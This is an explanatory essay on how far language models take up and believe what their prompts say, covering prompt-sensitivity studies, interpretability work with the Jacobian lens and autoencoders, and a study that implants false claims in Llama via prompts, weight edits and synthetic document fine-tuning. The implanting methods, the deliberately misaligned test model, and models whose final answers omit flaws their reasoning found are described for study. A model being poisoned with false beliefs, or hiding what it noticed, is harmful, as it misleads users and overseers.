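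A large shift after shuffling doesn't prove that a model ignores word order in normal text, because even a person could guess what "Tagalog Austria language the of official is" was meant to convey. Pairs such as "Austria owes Hungary money" and "Hungary owes Austria money" make a better test, because they contain the same words but have different meanings. Negation works best with claims whose probability starts near 0.5. If Tagalog starts at 0.1, its probability can't fall much, so a model that understood the denial would look much like one that ignored the text.

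Du and colleagues ran some of these comparisons on Pythia, a family of older open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question were significantly more persuasive than other contexts for most questions. The share varied by model but was at least 95% for open questions and 83% for yes-or-no questions. The effect therefore depends on which text is added, though a model could produce this result by matching names. Adding "Definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the word itself makes "yes" more likely.

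Negating the claim significantly changed the persuasion score for most questions, raising it for some and lowering it for others. We can infer little from this about whether the models understood "not", because the persuasion score doesn't measure the direction in which a model's answers moved. A model could get the same score whether it moved away from the denied answer, as it should, or towards it. The targeted score would distinguish these two cases.

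In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting political events into categories. The rules require close reading. For example, a prisoner's hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten" when he announces it, "protest" when he carries it out, and "yield" when he ends it after negotiations. A detailed codebook raised the models' average score from 0.457, with label names alone, to 0.633 out of 1. Yet reversing the order of its entries, which should have made no difference, changed 21.2% of their answers on a sample of 312 examples.

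The models always chose their most probable output, so chance can't explain the changes. In some cases, two answers may have been almost equally probable, so that a small change in the text would switch the model from one to the other. Even so, a rule's position on the page affected the answers in a way its meaning can't explain. The codebook also helped the models, so both its content and its arrangement influenced their answers.

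### Misleading instructions and random labels

Two studies from the early 2020s made many researchers doubt that models used the meaning of their prompts at all. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models could tell if one sentence implied another. Some prompts contained a proper instruction, such as a question about whether we are justified in inferring the second sentence from the first. Others contained a misleading instruction, such as a question about whether the first sentence was sports news, or irrelevant text, such as a remark between the two sentences about how long to boil bonito flakes for stock.

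Models that learned the task with irrelevant instructions did as well as those with proper ones, however many examples they received, and this included GPT-3, the largest model in the study. Every model did worse with at least one type of misleading instruction than with proper instructions, but often did about as well with another type. Leaving out the instruction usually made performance far worse, so having some text between the sentences helped even when it was unrelated to the task.

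Most of these models also received examples with correct answers, which could have shown them the task regardless of the instruction. But T0, a model trained to follow instructions, received no examples in one version of the test. The smaller version of T0 still did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, a variant trained on more tasks, performed differently with each type of instruction, but still did suspiciously well with the bad ones.

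Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving people online the same kind of test as the models. People had to judge whether one sentence implied another. When the text between the two sentences was a complaint about grammatical inflections, they were right 79% of the time, about as often as the models. They apparently ignored the complaint and did the most obvious task. Doing well with an irrelevant instruction is therefore not evidence that a reader failed to understand it.

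People and models differed on misleading instructions. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, while most of the models tended to answer whether one sentence implied the other. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern overall, though its results varied a lot between instructions. The difference between people and the earlier models is better evidence that those models weren't using the meaning of their instructions, because the instruction asked for something definite and people did it.

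Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, studied the examples in prompts rather than the instructions. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review to label. The researchers replaced the labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six models, scores fell by at most about 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

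When there are two possible labels, assigning them at random still leaves about half correct. But examples with only wrong labels also worked better than no examples. For one model, GPT-J, they preserved 97% of the examples' benefit on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score dropped by nearly 10 points. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

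Min and colleagues scored each answer against the truth, so a model would lose points for copying the wrong pattern but not for ignoring it. A film critic who received the same 16 reviews might understand the examples, notice that the labels were wrong, and still label reviews correctly. The results show that the models didn't need correct pairings, but not whether they made no use of the pairings or processed them and set them aside.

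### How newer models respond

Asking a model to follow a reversed rule gives a clearer result, because the model can succeed only by using the pairings of texts and labels. The evidence from small models conflicts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't learn flipped labels from examples, such as calling positive texts negative and negative texts positive. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, some with just over a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels in tasks such as detecting hate speech. The number of examples may be part of the explanation. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.

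Examples can also have too much influence. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight labeled descriptions of animals, followed by a description of a dog. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. When the labels were made-up words such as "foo" and "vex", four of the models assigned 42 to 67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

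Liu takes this to show that models retrieve an answer from the labels they are shown instead of inferring one. That may be true, but a person who saw eight animals called "foo" or "vex" would probably also answer with one of those words, so even an effect this large is compatible with a sensible reading of the examples.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared the influence of definitions with that of examples. They took codebooks for political texts and attached each definition to a different label, so that "rally" might come with the definition of a march. On all three sets of texts, Mistral-7B's answers matched the original label more often than the new definition, though on two sets most matched neither. On reports of American protests, 55.8% of its answers matched the original label and 10.75% matched the new definition. In a smaller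 test, Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large, matched the new definition more often, at 24.5%, but still matched the original label 57% of the time.

Examples had much more effect. When the prompt also contained similar texts labelled to fit the new definitions, the models' scores on the new scheme rose sharply. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama scored 0.79 out of 1 with these examples, compared with 0.39 when the examples kept their old labels. This contrasts with Min and colleagues' finding that labels hardly mattered, though the new study chose examples that resembled the text to be labelled.

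The resemblance may also be a simpler explanation for some of the benefit. With the original definitions and labels, a procedure that just picked the most common label among the examples, without understanding the definitions, achieved 74 to 93% of the improvement Mistral gained from the examples on two of the three datasets.

These codebook studies appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested more capable models on 1,012 questions with instructions that go against habits they acquired in training. For example, the models had to give advice without paragraph breaks or answer incorrectly on purpose. In English, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored 75.7% and 73.7%, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus scored 67.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%. On the questions that required answers contrary to fact, they scored 82%, 77%, 85% and 62%, respectively.

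Models that reasoned before answering generally did better. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54% with reasoning and 40% without. These results are far better than one would expect from models that ignored the meaning of their instructions, and developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero when asked for deliberately wrong answers, but a model that can write working software can probably understand "answer incorrectly". The failure seems more likely to come from a trained preference for correct answers.

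### Stating a concept and applying it

Another kind of test measures whether a model can use what it can explain. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, fake settlements that supposedly impressed visitors from a distance.

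Their argument is about exams. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few questions are enough to find out. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that marks each relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

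$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who gets every question in $S$ right must have the concept right. This is guaranteed only for interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer all of $S$ correctly and still have the concept wrong.

To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as an initial sign of understanding. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They classified about 28% of examples wrongly, and failed 40% of the time both when generating examples and when editing them. The researchers reported the classification failure rate as 0.55 because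 they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. It also criticises the doubling and the lack of a human baseline. The post is wrong to halve all three failure rates, since only the classification rate had been doubled. But the missing baseline is a serious problem, because the paper's argument depends on a claim about what people who can define a concept can do. The omission is also common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, recorded 305 that made no comparison with human performance and 146 that did.

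Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. Without the paper's doubling of the rates, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons before answering. In a further test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The error rate was 31% on average and 33% for o3-mini, so reasoning didn't bring a consistent improvement. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

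The study concerns concepts that the models learned in training, but the gap it describes could also arise with a text in a prompt. A model might take up the text well enough to repeat a claim but not well enough to apply it. For example, it might correctly report the census's finding that most Austrians speak Tagalog. If then told to assume the census is right and asked which phrasebook would help someone follow a conversation in a Viennese café, it might still recommend a German one.

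### When the text changes nothing

A targeted score of zero is as easy to misread as a high one, because a model that still answers "German" may have understood the census report and rejected it. Models may also have understood the swapped codebooks and rejected them. A person who found "rally" next to the definition of a march might suspect a misprint and keep using the word as usual.

A second question can help show whether this has happened. Suppose the answer to "What is the official language of Austria?" doesn't change, but the probability of "Tagalog" in answer to "Which language does the census report say most Austrians speak?" rises from almost nothing to 0.97. The report's content is then available to the model, even though it didn't affect the first answer. To rule out simple copying, the second question needs the same controls as the first, such as a reworded report and a question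 that requires an inference. Determining whether the model believes the report requires separate tests.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning identifies something that its answer leaves out. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that rested on faulty premises, and examined 31,172 responses from seven models that reason before answering. The final answer didn't mention the fault in 6,625 of the responses whose reasoning had identified it, or 27%. Anyone who graded only the final answers would have concluded that the models had missed these faults.

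## Evidence from inside the model

A model's answer and written reasoning can both leave out information the model inferred from a text. Its activations may contain that information, and a researcher with access to the model can record every activation. The usual tool for decoding them is a probe, a small decoder like the one Cheng and Cotterell trained to recover dropped pronouns from a model's activations.

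A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In an invented example, an activation has two entries, and the first is 1 for a Spanish passage and 0 for a French one. The next layer computes a score by multiplying the first entry by 0 and the second by 2, then adding the results. A probe could identify the language perfectly from the first entry, yet changing that entry from 1 to 0 would not change the score. If the next layer multiplied the first entry by 5 instead, the same change would lower the score by 5. The probe would be equally accurate in both models, so one has to change the entry to tell them apart.

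In a real model, the vector at each token has thousands of entries, and no single entry stands for "Spanish". Researchers first have to find the direction in which to change the vector.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for directions that affect a model's later output. Anthropic published the study in July 2026, and most of its experiments use the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

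Imagine nudging the residual stream very slightly at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later tokens, so it shifts the final-layer vector at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions and over 1,000 short texts:

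$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In a text that is about to mention a beach, many different nudges to the model's internal state might make "beach" more likely. Most of those effects are specific to that text, and averaging over many texts removes them. The average leaves each direction's general tendency to make the model output certain words, either immediately or later.

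To read an activation, one skips the remaining layers and applies the average matrix in their place:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The norm, the matrix $W_U$ and the softmax are the model's own last steps, which turn its final vector into token probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so treats a middle-layer vector as if it were in the final layer's format.

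The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so some mixture of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The J-space contains only mixtures of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

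Swapping one concept for another uses two J-lens vectors, $v_s$ for the source and $v_t$ for the target:

$$V = [v_s\;\; v_t], \qquad c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The matrix $V^{+}$ measures how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new activation contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this swap, Sonnet's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6.

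On 50 questions of this kind, the expected answer ranked first after the swap 70% of the time in Sonnet and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the vector for "ant" simply having some "6" mixed into it, because then both swaps should work at the same layers.

In a further test, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split the probe into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space content at its original values. Most of what the probe detected therefore did little to produce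 the answer.

However, the method often fails. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words worked in none of 48. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

### Swapping the language of a passage

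Gurnee and colleagues used a swap to find out what a model does with something it has picked up from a text. They gave Sonnet short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and set four kinds of task. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then exchanged the J-lens vector for the true language with that of another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

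| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the switch. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. The swap shows that the model wasn't relying on the word "Spanish" to write Spanish, though someone who only read the lens might have concluded that it was.

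The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the vectors at the passage were intact and attention could still draw on them. Perhaps the model kept writing Spanish because it took the language directly from the passage's tokens. Even then, continuing a passage and answering questions about it would depend on different routes through the model, but those routes might differ in where they get the information as much as in its form.

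### Counting characters without saying so

A second experiment made the swap at every token. It used passages with line breaks at a regular width, which a model can continue properly only if it tracks the length of each line. Sonnet had to continue the passage, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number.

When the model continued one of the passages, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 tokens. When asked for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more tokens, although it never had to write a number. The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties. The stated count became 65 and the letter became "S", but the line break didn't move. The pattern held across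 11 passages.

The swap didn't move the line break, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there were no numbers in the lens and so little to swap. The language experiment doesn't have this problem, since "Spanish" was present in every task. The two experiments together are stronger evidence than either is alone.

Similarly, someone writing a postcard starts a new line before running out of room, usually without counting letters, though they can count them if asked. Their sense of how much room is left is hard to use for anything else until they put it into words. The passage's line length likewise influenced what Sonnet wrote, whether or not the model could use it to work out a first letter. Uptake requires that the model can use such information for other tasks, and a fluent continuation doesn't show that it can.

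What the lens detects in a model can also depend on what the user asks. Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same past-tense passage. When the model was asked what word came next, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model's prediction fitted the tense. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still processing the passage. Since only the question differed, it is hard to say how much a model has taken from a text without specifying the task.

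Each of these is a property of a whole passage and can be named in one word. The claim that professional bakers use frozen butter is more complicated, and a model may process such claims differently.

### Removing most of what the lens can read

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content in bulk. At each token, over a range of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those words would have stopped the model from giving its answer even if it had worked one out.

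Most of Sonnet's predictions on ordinary text stayed the same after the deletion. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step, such as the one about spiders, fell to almost zero when the deletion covered the widest range of layers. In a set of 14 tasks, the deletion barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and a common type of reading test in which the model answers by copying a phrase from the passage. The model became much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

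If a model can copy the right phrase from a passage after losing most of the content that the lens can detect, a high score on a reading test is weak evidence that the model could use the passage for anything else. A summary seems to be better evidence, though it still doesn't prove understanding.

The model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems also fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps substituted for the deleted content, because the model could read its intermediate results in its own text.

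They describe the tasks that survived as "automatic", by analogy with what people do without concentrating. The label is awkward for a multiple-choice exam, which most people have to concentrate on. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that one could define a model's automatic tasks as the ones that don't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. They also can't yet predict which group a new task will fall into. The swaps avoid this difficulty because they compare different uses of the same information, so nobody has to classify the tasks beforehand.

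### Reactions that appear before the request

The lens can also show how a model interprets a message before it has read the whole message. In one example, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and says that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1000 mg, which is standard, or 8000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the top words in the lens included "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one.

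This is close to the test proposed on the baking page, which is to change a number and check whether the response changes too. The words also refer to danger, which the message doesn't mention. To produce them, the model had to combine the dose with what it had learned about the drug in training.

Gurnee and colleagues found no such reaction in the base model, which is the model before developers train it further to behave as an assistant (post-training). At the same word, the base model's top entries were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Post-training seems to have changed when the reaction appears.

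They tested this on nine messages in which a user mentions a death in passing while asking something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, and as they did, "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" reached the top of the lens. In the post-trained model, such words were often also at or near the top while it was processing the user's message, whereas in the base model they usually didn't appear there until the reply. Ten messages about unnoticed hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, showed the same pattern.

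A likely explanation is that a base model has to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's, whereas a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's and can use those tokens to prepare a reply. The base model's list of "pain", "now" and "feels" therefore doesn't mean that it missed the overdose, since it may have stored the dose in a form the lens doesn't pick up and used it later, when the reply required it.

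These comparisons involved reading the lens without swapping anything, so they don't show how much the early reactions contributed to the replies. They also used few prompts. A word such as "grief" in the lens means that the model is disposed to mention grief, which doesn't establish that it feels any.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months before the lens, describes a way to get whole sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both models together and reward them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.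 Leaving out something important should make the rebuilding harder, so training favours informative descriptions.

Nothing in this procedure directly rewards true descriptions. Suppose one person describes paintings over the telephone to another, who tries to repaint them. After months of practice, they could develop a private code in which "a cheerful harbour" means a patch of blue in the lower left corner. The copies would be good, but the descriptions would mislead anyone else who heard them. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar concern about natural language autoencoders. Because the second model trains alongside the first, it can learn to use details that the first has invented.

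The autoencoder and the lens disagree about one conversation. A user wrote in English, late at night, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early tokens. The lens may have missed a representation that doesn't correspond to single words, or the autoencoder may have added a plausible detail that the model didn't represent.

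This conversation was one of six in a test where an automated investigator used either the lens or the autoencoder to check 18 claims about what was going on inside the model. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four conversations and worse on two. On the Russian conversation, the lens scored 6.0 out of 10 and the autoencoder scored 9.9. But the answer key came from findings researchers had made with autoencoders, so a high score for the autoencoder is weak evidence of its accuracy.

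Better evidence comes from models with peculiarities that researchers planted, because the researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with autoencoders outperformed the alternatives at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. This supports using the descriptions of activations as leads, but it doesn't show that any particular description is true.

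### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens is limited to descriptions that fit in one token. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and it may miss ideas that have no short name. Gurnee and colleagues tried building vectors for longer words from passages that lead up to those words. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, which the single-token vectors couldn't do. One weakness of the new vectors is that they sometimes point to the final answer before the model has gone through the intermediate steps.

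The lens also doesn't show how its words relate to one another. "Austria", "Hungary" and "owes" could all be near the top whichever country owed the money. This may be the lens's most serious limitation for judging whether a model has understood a sentence.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the study. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he believes the study's central claims that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to it. He expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)", for instance for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour that researchers can then test with other methods.

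Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, wrote another invited commentary. It appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They find strong evidence that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report in a way that others aren't. They are less sure that these form a single system. The lens selects directions for their influence on later words, so we should expect the directions it finds to be unusually influential. Each might influence later words through a separate mechanism.

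At least one attempt to reproduce the results failed. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On one measure, the Jacobian lens did worse in all 11 layers. It ranked the right answer 11,184th at the first layer and didn't rank it in single digits until the last, where the logit lens ranked it first. The post had averaged over only 30 texts, but raising the number to 150 made almost no difference.

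Some of this fits the original study, in which the Jacobian lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting a model's next word but the best at finding unspoken intermediate steps. That can't fully explain the failure, because the post reports that the lens also lost on a task where the theory predicts it should win. The number of texts probably didn't cause the failure either, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough for the lens to beat the others on Sonnet. GPT-2 may be too small to have a J-space worth reading. According to *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform*, others have reproduced many of the main results on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger open model. The failure therefore casts more doubt on whether the findings hold for every language model than on whether they hold for Claude.

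### Access and experience

The "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of human consciousness. On this theory, the brain has many specialised circuits that work in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared network that makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark in their commentary. They are particularly struck that training produced this arrangement without anyone designing it, and describe swapping the contents of a workspace as something neuroscientists can only dream of.

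They also suggested tests that researchers use on people. One suggestion led to an experiment with sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Sonnet had to name the country described in one task and a different country in the other. Deleting the representation of "France" from the early part of the layers where the J-space is active hardly affected the first task, but it made the model wrongly name France about five times as often in the second. So the model needed that representation to avoid the obvious answer, but not to give it.

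Dehaene and Naccache also list many differences. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought going, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. They first thought that the J-space held too much, because around 25 words can be active in it at once, while people can keep only three or four things in mind. Later experiments with lists of unrelated words lowered the estimate to about six, with only one or two at any single layer.

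Whether any of this amounts to consciousness depends on what the word means. In 1995 Ned Block, the philosopher who imagined the conversational lookup table, distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting vinegar. Block worried that scientists who relied on people's reports were measuring access consciousness but believed they were measuring phenomenal consciousness.

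The language experiment is only about access. It shows that "Spanish" was available for naming an author, and the result would be the same whether or not the model experienced anything. Dehaene and Naccache don't think there is a further question about experience. They think its supposed mystery will disappear once we can explain in enough detail how conscious information is processed.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more doubtful. The workspace theory grew out of comparisons between what people are and aren't conscious of. These comparisons all involve a living brain in a living body, so the theory could leave out conditions that humans always meet and language models never do. For instance, if experience requires living cells, even a perfect workspace made of computer chips wouldn't produce it. They consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models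 from research on the models' internal mechanisms, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything.

A model's descriptions of its own experience don't settle the matter either. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted J-space content while Sonnet was narrating its stream of consciousness, the model still wrote fluently, but in a flat, mechanical style. The deletion had the same effect when the model was describing someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The description stayed detailed but read more like a log of events. The deleted content evidently helps the model write about experience, including that of imaginary people, so the flatter style doesn't show that the deletion removed an experience behind the words.

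## Whether a model believes what its prompt tells it

When Sonnet named a famous author in the language of a passage, it used a fact about the text that it had no reason to doubt. The baking page contradicts what a model has learned in training, so a model could use the page's claims in many tasks without treating any of them as true. Slocum and colleagues, whose October 2025 study supplied those claims, tried to measure the difference between using a claim and believing it. They define "belief depth" as how far a claim given to a model behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They judge it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for things it already knows.

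Use and challenge will matter most to someone who sides with Ryle about belief, and activations to someone who sides with Fodor.

### Three ways to supply a claim

The study used 24 claims, nearly all of them false, which the researchers sorted by how hard they expected each to be to implant.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge ("egregious") | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
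| Sounds plausible but is wrong on inspection | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Misreports an event from before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Concerns an event from after the data ends | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |

The cake claim is in the egregious group, along with the claims that honeybees break the sound barrier and that Western spies made up the Berlin Wall. For each claim, the researchers had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. They then gave the claim to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in three ways.

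The simplest method was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. Claude wrote 20 for each claim, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

They also edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit. It finds a layer that seems to hold a fact and changes that layer's weights so that the subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) leads to a new object (450°F instead of 350°F). AlphaEdit handles only short statements, so the researchers had to break each description into single sentences.

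The most laborious method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and trained Llama on the mixture. Training on less varied text, paraphrases of a single description, worked about as well when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well when they asked about its consequences.

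### Using the claim

The tests of use involve the oven temperature only indirectly. In one, the model writes code for a smart oven or builds a web page with a sample recipe. In another, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. In the third, it roughly estimates something several steps away, such as how much bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out answers it found ambiguous.

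Prompted claims and trained-in claims both affected the model's responses in all three kinds of task, though egregious claims had less effect in the practical tasks. Direct edits mostly failed, changing one aspect of a fact but leaving the rest of the model's picture unchanged. Prompted and trained models also gave the false answers when the researchers asked the direct questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

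The model's answers are good evidence of uptake from a prompt, because the crude copying program could not infer a maintenance budget from an oven temperature. They are weaker evidence of acceptance, because a model that was only going along with the prompt could give the same answers. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it also scored well on direct questions.

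A model can also mention a claim without relying on it. One invented finding was that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the northeastern United States. The prompted model cited the finding as a reason for growing interest in such programmes and estimated $23 million. The edited model never mentioned it and estimated $23.4 million, while the trained model estimated $66 million. These are single answers, and such estimates vary a lot by chance, but the prompted model seems to have mentioned the finding without using it in the calculation.

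### Defending it

The prompted models and the trained ones responded differently to the challenges. In one challenge, a new instruction told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim was true. A third was a debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 argued for four turns that the claim was false.

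Most trained-in claims survived, apart from some of the egregious ones, but prompted claims did much worse. For example, one false claim was that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% of voters rejected it. After the warning about fine-tuning, the trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model answered that it had failed. When the researchers told the prompted model that its previous answer came from a different model with false beliefs, it gave the amendment's real name and the 59% figure. The prompt had changed the model's answers but left its earlier knowledge intact, and the model returned to that knowledge once it was given a reason to doubt the false claim.

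Longer reasoning did little to make a model reject claims it had been trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, on six of the claims and got it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In at most 10% of cases, it switched between treating a claim as true and treating it as false partway through its reasoning. For the cake claim, it mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

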